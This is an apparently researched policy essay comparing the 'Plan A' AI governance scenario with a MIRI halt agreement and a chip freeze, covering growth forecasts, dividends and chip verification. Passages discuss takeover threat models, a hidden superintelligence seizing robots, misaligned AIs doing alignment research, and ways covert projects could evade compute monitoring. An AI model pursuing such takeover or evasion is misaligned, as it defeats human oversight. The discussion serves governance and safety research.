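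The starting figure is consistent with the permit prices. If companies bought permits for all 80 million robots in one year, they would pay $16 trillion, or about $60,000 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. A later figure, $1 million each, would total $270 trillion a year, more than twice what the world produces now. Redistributing today's wealth could not pay for that, so the dividend depends on the growth forecast being right. Adults outside America and China would get far less, an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035.

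### Krier's objections

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, does not expect growth of 50% in 2032, let alone 85%. In passages quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he argues that the model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and properly integrated into firms, and then to machines that build more machines. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, also finds the economic argument weak, even for readers who accept the technological one.

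The authors reply that they have explained their reasoning at length and that Krier does not engage with it. In the comments, one of them suggests that the real disagreement is about capability, with Krier doubting that AI will ever fully automate the production of robots and chips. If it did, the author argues, very fast growth would be hard to avoid. Another commenter objects that people can believe in superintelligence and still expect it to spread slowly, or expect customers to pay extra for things made by people. The author is unconvinced but allows that Krier might just be predicting delays. That seems the fairer reading, and delays are enough to make a forecast for 2032 wrong.

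They also disagree about whether people would keep their jobs. Krier had shared a model based on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising in what they are least bad at. The author answers that AI could make far more efficient use of the resources people need to survive. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. The wages Restrepo describes follow the price of compute and could fall very low. The authors have the stronger argument about the long run, but it does not support their dates.

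Krier's criticism of the dividend is stronger. He describes the permits as "state-administered scarcity rents", because the government creates a shortage and then charges companies for relief from it, and he calls the arrangement de facto nationalisation. The authors reply that the AI companies stay private, and one of them considers tradable permits the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. They also deny assuming that AI companies keep all the profits, since the makers of chips and robots would do well too and publishing research would sharply cut the AI companies' profits. Even if all of this is true, the government could still become the main source of income for nearly everyone.

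Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains why such an income might not last. After the Industrial Revolution, elites had good reasons to educate workers and improve their conditions, and workers who were literate and lived close together could organise strikes. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to keep paying them. Kokotajlo also worries that people will become "just mouths to feed". He hopes that open research and honest AI advisers would help voters notice in time if they were losing power. While it lasted, a dividend of a million dollars a year would also give people some economic power.

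### Other forecasts and the jobs data

Many economists expect bottlenecks to slow growth from AI. Suppose AI does half of the economy's tasks for free, and all the workers move to the other half. If every product needs both kinds of task, output can only double. Automating nine-tenths of tasks allows a tenfold increase. To keep output growing at 85% a year, the share of tasks that still need people would have to shrink by 46% every year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* describes a model of these "weak links" by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which explosive growth might become detectable after 2100.

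Even forecasters who expect a lot from AI give figures far below Plan A's. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, modelled three paths to 2030. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. RAND, a policy research organisation, compared economies that embrace autonomous AI agents with economies that use AI only as a tool. Researchers at Epoch AI published a forecast that they predicted economists would call insanely high and people in AI would call insanely low.

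| Forecast | Growth |
|---|---|
| Plan A scenario | About 85% a year by 2032–33 |
| Jones and colleagues, extreme change | 15% a year by 2030 |
| Epoch AI | 10% a year by 2035 |
| RAND | 3.8 percentage points a year more with agents than with tools, 2025–2045 |
| Jones and colleagues, modest change | Less than half a percentage point extra by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4% higher in total by 2040 |

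These forecasts do not all assume the same technology. Plan A assumes that AI does physical as well as cognitive work, which removes most of the weak links. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that if labour were free, only physical limits would constrain growth, so the assumption to check is how quickly robots can be built. According to Epoch AI, robot production doubles about every three years on average, and a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, which is 30 times current output. At that rate, building the scenario's 80 million humanoids would take 160 years instead of about six. Epoch expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, and many of the 80 million could be simpler machines, but the number still looks very hard to reach.

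Growth models can hide this problem. Epoch AI's GATE model predicts dramatic gains over about a decade despite bottlenecks. But it assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, which Epoch concedes leads to some unrealistic predictions.

The available jobs data are very different from what the scenario describes for the 2030s. A September 2025 study from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which forecasts the effects of economic policy, found that employment in jobs AI could automate completely had fallen by 0.75% since 2021, and that growth in occupations highly exposed to AI had slowed since 2022.

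AI may not have caused either change, and the figures are more than a year old, a long time for this technology. A small effect would also be hard to detect. On the modest path that Jones and colleagues modelled, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. These figures cannot refute a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, but they give little support to one that needs growth to speed up so much within six years.

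### If growth stays ordinary

The safety case for Plan A holds even if economic growth is slow. AI systems could become dangerous inside a few data centres while the rest of the economy grew at 3% a year, and the capability ceiling, inspections and published research would be just as useful. Mowshowitz thinks Plan A is too optimistic about growth, but that this does not change its recommendations much. Slow growth would be a reason to drop the plan only if it happened because AI failed to improve, rather than because firms and factories failed to keep up with it.

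The growth cap would no longer have a purpose. A country that grew at 4% a year while its rival grew at 3% would gain only about 10% on it in a decade, too little for the rival to fear conquest. Permits would also lose their value, since companies pay for them only when they want more robots and chips than the cap allows. Without permit revenue there would be no citizens' dividend, and the agreement would lose one of its main attractions for voters. Part of the case for Plan A over halting AI altogether is that people would see benefits while they waited.

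The hardest case would be if AI replaced many office workers but robots came slowly. Millions of people could then lose their incomes while the economy grew at 4 or 5% a year, and permits might raise far too little to support them. Governments would need another source of money. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, which The Next Web (2026) compares to the Alaskan fund that pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenues. AI companies would provide part of the money, the fund would invest in businesses that make or use AI, and citizens would receive the returns. OpenAI also raised the idea of taxing automated labour.

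Alex Bores, a New York politician who was then running for Congress, proposed a dividend that would give Americans a claim on the gains if AI dramatically raised productivity and concentrated wealth, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The money would fund direct payments, retraining and AI oversight. Unlike Plan A's dividend, this one does not require anyone to believe in 85% growth beforehand. But if the payments depended on a dramatic rise in productivity, office workers who lost their jobs in an otherwise ordinary economy might get nothing.

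## Halting AI development or capping chips instead

Plan A lets AI systems reach the level of the best human experts before governments hold them there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop sooner and for much longer, and published a draft agreement for doing so in November 2025. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), who also helped write Plan A, treat this draft as the text of Plan S, the indefinite halt. They recommend either Plan A or Plan S as the lasting arrangement after a short slowdown. Others would let AI keep improving but stop the chip supply from growing, which is nearly the reverse of Plan A.

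### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council and could later admit others with enough power or leverage over AI. They would press every other country to join by offering security and access to AI, and could resort to sanctions if that failed. A narrower deal would delay development only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

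The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. No training run could use more than 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is so low that it would be illegal to train even some models that were behind the frontier when Scher and colleagues wrote again from scratch. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

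Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. This cap fits the training limits fairly well. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common training format. At half that speed, 16 of them would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10^24. Someone who broke the rules on such a cluster could do a little training without the required approval, but would struggle to do any that the agreement bans outright. Larger clusters would operate under inspection and mostly run existing models.

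Limits on compute alone are not enough, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, the largest cluster that governments could safely ignore would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor those even if they could. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of improvement, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's.

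The coalition would therefore ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest forbidden research.

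People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could build systems for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. Governments could begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add the more burdensome restrictions as political support grew.

Scher and colleagues say their proposed agreement would deprive the world of useful AI capabilities and the United States of its technological lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could abuse their power over AI infrastructure and researchers, though Scher and colleagues consider the present race a greater threat to freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

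Another problem is that the agreement mostly controls training and leaves existing models in use, which is safe only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could already do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that companies are close to having such a model or already have one. The training limits also allow more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms have kept to the threefold trend, 10^24 operations can now train a model that would have needed 3 × 10^24 in late 2025, which is not far from the amount used for DeepSeek-R1. A version for 2027 would probably need lower limits and some control over what existing models may do.

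### Whether AI can help to align AI

MIRI and the AI Futures Project agree that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but Plan A relies on AI systems to do most of the alignment research. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks this would fail. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares predicts that people working with AI on alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but he doubts that people would listen and expects them to continue anyway.

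Scher and colleagues give some reasons for this pessimism. The first AI systems able to do such research may be too weak to solve alignment quickly. Stronger systems would have a better chance, but building them before anyone has solved alignment is what makes AI dangerous. The systems doing the research must also either be aligned already, so that they are really trying to solve the problem, or be misaligned but still possible to get useful work from. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely, and that it would be hard to know whether either was true.

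Plan A addresses the point about speed fairly well, because it would give expert-level systems years to work on the problem, but it does less about trust, because extra years do not by themselves help people tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Scher and colleagues say automated alignment research might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but that relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble.

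Soares nonetheless calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes "has a shot". The switch would take unusual competence and luck, since leaders would have to heed warning signs that he generally expects people to ignore.

Switching from Plan A to a halt would be easiest in the first years, when governments would be setting up the inspections and chip records that a halt also needs and AI would still be a modest part of the economy. By 2035, the scenario has AI systems doing most work and Americans living largely on payments funded by AI, so stopping would take away most of their income. Leaders could more easily extend Plan A's pause at the expert level for as long as they liked. But that would leave millions of systems able to do AI research in operation,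 and the MIRI agreement is meant to stop development before such systems exist.

### The case against a long halt

The AI Futures Project rejected Plan S mainly because it expects a halt to be unstable and hard to win support for. A plan that takes thirty years needs a much sturdier agreement than one that takes ten. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. With a 2% yearly risk, the chances are 82% and 55%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would probably change over time.

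The collapse of a deal would be less disastrous if the world had used the time well. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that a deal brings much less benefit if AI hardly advances during it and does little useful work. Under Plan A, AI systems would work on alignment and on defences against other dangers during the pause, whereas under a halt people would have to make that progress by themselves.

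Secret projects also become more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. One of Plan A's authors described a scenario set in 2040, after ten years without AI progress. The economy has adapted, and talks on how to restart safely drag on. A hidden project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The same project would be less of a threat under Plan A, because lawful AI systems would be far ahead of it.

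Even very slow progress is enough to cause this problem. Suppose the research ban worked well and algorithms became only 1.2 times as efficient each year instead of three times. After thirty years they would still be about 240 times as efficient, and anyone who also had better chips would gain more than that. MIRI acknowledges that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves.

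One commenter proposed making the halt harder to undo. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many of their existing AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They would also break up the teams that know how to build this equipment. The commenter estimated that if the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, and could revive the agreement in the meantime. Scher and colleagues also think rebuilding might take a decade or more, but their proposal leaves the chips in place because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought this version had a better chance politically.

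The same Plan A author thought that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden stock of chips would then be worth much more. The commenter replied that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and that a secret project could not buy new ones. The commenter also argued that governments that had blown up their own factories would plainly be serious about bombing anyone else's. The last reply was that a hidden superintelligence could try to seize a vast number of robots and large data centres under Plan A. If the industry had been dismantled, it would find few of either and have to build its own, which spies and satellites would probably notice.

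These replies are good, but they depend on governments staying committed for decades. The commenter was hopeful about that too, and thought the great powers might be as friendly in a century as France and Germany are today, after a hundred years of progress since 1926. The example is awkward because Europe went to war in 1939, only thirteen years into that period.

The economic cost would also be very large. The commenter guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as big as dismantling the chip industry would, because investors would fear that the initial pause might become permanent. Another participant objected that delaying enormous economic growth by a century is far worse than delaying it by ten years. Plan A also allows a lot of growth in the meantime, if its economic forecast is right.

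### How long a pause needs to be

Scher and colleagues give no end date. They would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving such problems over many years and experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work. Leaders might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first as well. They say a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. They would prepare for a long halt, because leaders can end one early if the problem proves easier than expected.

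This is sensible if a longer halt has no drawbacks until the extra time is used. But companies, voters and rival governments would react to the expected length from the start. A ten-year plan with visible benefits may win support that a halt of unknown length cannot, and losing that support could leave the world with no pause at all. The answer depends on how frightened governments are when they negotiate, so neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project can settle it by argument alone.

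Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to make people more intelligent. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to raise average IQ by 45 points (three standard deviations) through genetic engineering or other means. People with that much more intelligence might solve alignment or find a safer way forward that nobody today can imagine. The reader compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible life decision while drunk or tired.

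The Plan A author who replied was unconvinced, because smarter people might build superintelligence sooner, and many of those racing to build it today are already very intelligent. The author thought that reliable lie detectors, better public reasoning, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe could help as much. Most people would have to accept the technology first, so the author thought such a large change across the population was at least about 40 years away, and unlikely even within 60.

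Producing a smaller group of enhanced researchers would take less time, but still a long time. The pseudonymous researcher kman, who had co-written a proposal for editing the genes of adults, said in the same discussion that the proposal now looked much too optimistic without big breakthroughs. Kman thinks changes made before birth will quite likely work within a couple of decades. Children born in the mid-2040s would begin research careers around 2070, so a halt starting in 2027 would have to last more than 40 years. With a 5% risk of collapse each year, a halt would have a 10% chance of lasting 45 years. With a 2% risk, the chance would be 40%. Enhancement may be worth pursuing anyway, but it is a poor reason to choose a long halt unless the agreement is extremely stable.

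### Freezing chips and letting software advance

Plan A gets most of its progress from compute and holds software back. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues for starting the other way round. Governments would ban building new chips and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software.

The "dry tinder" is the stock of chips and unused algorithms that would speed up a renewed race. Plan A would increase the world's AI compute about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040, and an intelligence explosion that began with so many chips would be far quicker. Companies would also publish new algorithms that the Consortium considered too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the deal could start using them all almost at once. Under a chip freeze, companies would already be using most of the good algorithms, and the stock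 of chips would stay small.

Davidson's main argument for freezing chips is that governments could change their minds more easily. If they found that software progress was producing AI systems they could not trust, they could allow more chips and rely on compute instead. The chips would take some time to build, but few people would object. If governments began with Plan A and then found they could not catch cheating quickly enough, they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums. Davidson points out that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its products. It would resist losing the products altogether much more strongly.

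Governments would also learn a lot in the first few years, including how well they could find secret projects and detect violations, so it makes sense to start with whichever policy is easier to abandon. Davidson is not sure which approach is safer overall, and thinks the AI Futures Project is unsure too.

He acknowledges two large drawbacks. Companies with plenty of compute can run very big models with readable chains of thought, but with few chips they would be tempted to use smaller models that think in neuralese. Davidson replies that researchers will have to learn to align such systems at some point. Under Plan A they could do so with the help of highly capable, readable AI, whereas under a chip freeze the AI helping them would be weaker. Plan A has the stronger case here, provided that its slowdown lasts long enough for that more capable AI to be developed.

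The other drawback is leakage, because a secret project can copy an algorithm more easily than it can steal a data centre. Davidson suggests improving security and favouring algorithms that, like the transformer, help most in large training runs. Companies could also design their chips and software to work together, so that the best software would run badly on anyone else's hardware. Davidson calls these partial fixes, and they would work better against small groups than against a government with a large hidden cluster.

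A chip freeze would remove a lot of the growth in effective compute. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that rate and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about 7.5 times a year. Without new chips, the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, which is slightly more than half of the growth when counted in doublings.

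Even at a threefold gain each year, ten years of progress in algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 59,000, while Plan A would multiply the stock of chips by about 10,000 between 2030 and 2040. A freeze would be slower than Plan A only if the shortage of chips also held back research on algorithms. It probably would to some extent, because researchers need chips for experiments, and past gains came while the supply was growing rapidly. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who called this approach "Plan A*", thought that in many cases heavy restrictions on compute would gain 15 to 30 years by themselves.

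That estimate depends on how strong the feedback loop in AI research is. If *r* is high enough, AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion on existing chips despite a freeze. Governments would then have to limit automated AI research as well, which means judging what counts as forbidden research, a difficulty Plan A shares. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but trusted them to control physical objects such as factories. This is a good reason to include chips in any agreement, but it does not show that controlling chips would be enough.

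A freeze would also keep each country's share of compute at its current level. Forethought puts the shares before a deal at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Under Plan A, they would shift to 35%, 20% and 45% by 2040. Davidson worries that Plan A would leave China too strong if the deal then broke down. A freeze would avoid that, but China would find it hard to accept a ten-to-one disadvantage.

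These options are hard to compare fairly because nobody has publicly worked through any rival to Plan A as a scenario in nearly as much depth, as Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A*, a post listing ideas for further research. Larsen wants people to write such scenarios for the best competitors. Plan A's weaknesses are easier to find partly because it is described in so much detail. A year-by-year account of a chip freeze would have to explain who decides how fast software may improve, and one of a halt would have to explain what keeps successive governments from ending it over thirty years.

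| | MIRI agreement | Plan A | Chip freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Allowed, but tracked | Allowed, under agreed caps | Banned at first |
| Training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 | Allowed under a rising capability ceiling | Allowed, with slow progress |
| Research on algorithms | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Restricted and published | Main source of progress, guarded against theft |
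| AI available to the public | Existing models and specialised systems | Expert-level systems by 2035 | Improves as software does |
| Delay to superintelligence | Possibly decades | About ten years | 15–30 years, on one commenter's guess |
| If the deal collapses | Race resumes with the chips then in existence | Race is much faster unless countries destroy the new chips | Race resumes with few extra chips |
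| Main weakness | Has to last a long time | Builds up compute | Stolen software and AI that is harder to understand |

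## Finding the world's AI chips and limiting secret projects

Plan A, the MIRI agreement and a chip freeze would all fail if one side secretly kept a large stock of chips. Each would therefore need a count of the world's AI chips. Nobody expects a perfect count, so the parties would have to judge how much compute a government could hide and how far a secret project could get with it.

### Why governments would count chips

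AI chips come from a handful of companies, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm in secret. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that only a few firms, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design the chips, and only a few factories can make them, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, or probably for some years. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by closing the few factories that exist.

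Large stocks of chips are also hard to hide after they are sold, because running them takes so much power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

### From the factory to an inspected site

The two governments would first take joint control of new chip production. They would tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every chip through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data centre.

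Each country would then declare the chips it already has, and the other would compare the declaration with the sellers' records. In one recent example of a mismatch, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled to China, though nobody has proved it. Records can also expose very small deals. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, used procurement records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought within about seven months.

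Chips could help to prove where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. An owner could unplug the chip to avoid the test, but the missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit. Inspectors would have to check in person any older chips that lack the necessary security features.

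Finally, the countries would move the chips to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where the other side could inspect them and monitor their use. If control of new production worked, the countries would mostly need to search for hidden chips once, at the start, because a secret project could not replace chips that wore out.

Public information is not enough for such a count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. They expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Governments with access to every seller's records should do better, at least for chips that passed through honest companies.

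### How much China could hide

In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might still strongly suspect one. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and that both governments act competently.

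The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, each with the capacity of one H100 chip. The interval of 0.1% to 1.4% is therefore 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The team's median for the size of a secret project was about 1.5 million, or 0.75%, before allowing for detection. In the scenario's covert-project branch, the project has only about 500,000, or 0.25%. Alexander says that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. The 1.5% they miss is slightly above the top of the interval, so it is a pessimistic figure rather than the expected result.

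The estimate combines uncertain judgments about how many chips China could divert and how likely the United States would be to notice. Larsen calls it the team's "current best guess" and says that many members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

Existing smuggling offers a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), in breach of American export controls. It reached this figure in two ways:

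- Indictments and news reports described nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up on the assumption that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. That assumption draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the plausible range is 10% to 80%.
- Epoch AI also multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the volume each might handle. This follows earlier work at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the data were probably unreliable.

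The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which is fairly good agreement given how little they have in common.

| Estimate | Amount | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: hidden by China when a deal starts | 0.2–2.8 million H100-equivalents | 0.1–1.4% |
| Alexander: existing chips that inspectors miss | About 3 million H100-equivalents | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI: smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | About 3% |
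| Koopmanschap and Barten: untraced after further work | About 1 million chips | About 5% |

Epoch AI's 3% includes cases already known to investigators. Excluding them leaves about 360,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of the world stock, which is also just above the AI Futures Project's interval. Those smugglers had about two years and faced weaker enforcement than they would under Plan A. But a diversion effort by the Chinese state would be better organised than a grey market, and it could hide chips made in China, for which no foreign company has sales records. The interval seems to be the right order of magnitude, but its lower end looks optimistic.

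### What a secret project could do with 1%

Suppose a secret project has 1% of the world's compute and the declared sector has the other 99%. A training run that would take the whole declared sector a month would take the project 99 months, or just over eight years. If AI chips mostly fail after five years, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes, the project would lose most of its chips with about 60% of the work done. If its algorithms were ten times as efficient, the same run would take about ten months.

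The project could also wait for better algorithms before starting. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the fastest schedule would be to wait two years and then train for eleven months, finishing in under three years instead of eight. If they improved by only 20% a year, the fastest schedule would still take nearly eight years. Most of the protection therefore comes from slow progress in algorithms, which is why Plan A restricts research on them.

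However, no company would use every declared chip for a single run. If a company's month-long run used 5% of the declared compute, the secret project could match it in five months with the same algorithms. Even 500,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI agreement's limit, in about a month. Plan A's inspectors therefore could not promise to prevent all secret training, but they would aim to keep a secret project too slow to overtake everyone else.

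Larsen gives the team's rule that an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long with a tenth of the research compute (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If half of the declared compute goes to AI research, as the scenario roughly assumes, a project with 1% of the total would have about a fiftieth of the research compute that the declared sector would have had in an open race. If the rule holds over that range, the project would need about 21 years (range 8 to 34) to make the progress that an open race would make in one year. This fits Alexander's figure of "somewhere north of a decade" for a project with 1.5%.

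One reader found such a long delay hard to believe, because the pause in the scenario begins about a year before superintelligence would have arrived and the secret project can read nearly all the research that companies publish afterwards. An author replied that the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 200 million elsewhere. The reply answers the objection on compute, but published algorithms would still shorten the delay. The rule also depends on how fast software improves, and Larsen says this is the source of most of its uncertainty.

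Theft would shorten it further. A project that stole a finished model's weights would not need to train that model. It could also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. Larsen wants better estimates of how much a project could gain this way. He also says the plan depends somewhat on the two governments eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent weight theft.

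### Searching for hidden data centres

Inspectors could look for the buildings as well as the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites and other methods would find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tried to disguise them. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

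Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 5 to 50 such sites. Monitoring the public electricity grid might not reveal them, because a government might be able to power a site in secret. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate up to a few hundred megawatts. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so the power needed for a given amount of compute falls tenfold in about five years.

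A secret project's people may be easier to find than its buildings, because a large project needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom could talk, and spies could look for them. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment where their products went, and sending inspectors to suspicious sites. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at over 70%. That guess assumes governments have already destroyed their chip factories, and it still leaves a substantial chance that the project would stay hidden.

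By 2040 in the scenario, the parties are confident that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. The authors think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without these tools, but they are less sure of this.

### Many small clusters

A developer can also divide a training run among many small clusters. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. The MIRI agreement would leave clusters just below 16 H100-equivalents unregistered, and an evader might try to combine hundreds of them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied whether monitoring the American electricity grid would expose such a network.

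A 16-chip cluster with cooling draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. It would be obvious in a home. A business might ordinarily use that much power, but most businesses use far less at night. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as steady as a cluster's. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. Parshall estimates that at the peak of electricity theft by cannabis growers in British Columbia, some 4,000 sites were using 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The local utility cut the theft by more than 80%.

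A careful evader would put each cluster behind the meter of a business that used at least five times as much power. Parshall finds about 235,000 suitable sites in the United States, too many to search completely, but inspectors need to find only one cluster to expose the network. If *k* of *N* sites contain a cluster, the chance that *n* random visits miss them all is about e^(−*kn*/*N*), so a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3*N*/*k* visits. A run of 10^26 operations that had to finish within two years would need 131 clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

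| Size of secret run (operations) | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | About 2,600 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | About 270 |

Larger runs are therefore easier to catch, because they need more clusters. For a run of a given size, small clusters suit the evader better, because far more businesses could hide them. If the 10^26 run used 18 clusters of 128 chips instead of 131 clusters of 16, inspectors would need only about 1,600 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every cluster they visit. Evaders could do better by hiding clusters in much larger businesses. That would raise the inspections needed for the 10^26 run to about 6,700 a year, which is still feasible.

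These results are encouraging for cases where a government wants to catch private groups in its own country, but they do not apply well to secret state projects. Parshall assumes accurate meter readings and leaves out power generated off the grid. China's government could falsify the readings for its own sites, and the United States would be unlikely to get permission for thousands of surprise inspections of Chinese businesses each year.

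### Cheaper training and a late start

By Parshall's figures, if better algorithms let 10^25 operations do the work of 10^26, an evader would need only a tenth as many clusters, and inspectors would have to make about nine times as many visits. That tenfold gain would take just over two years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and nearly thirteen if they improved by 20% a year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the controls on factories or on declared data centres, because those controls apply to chips governments already know about.

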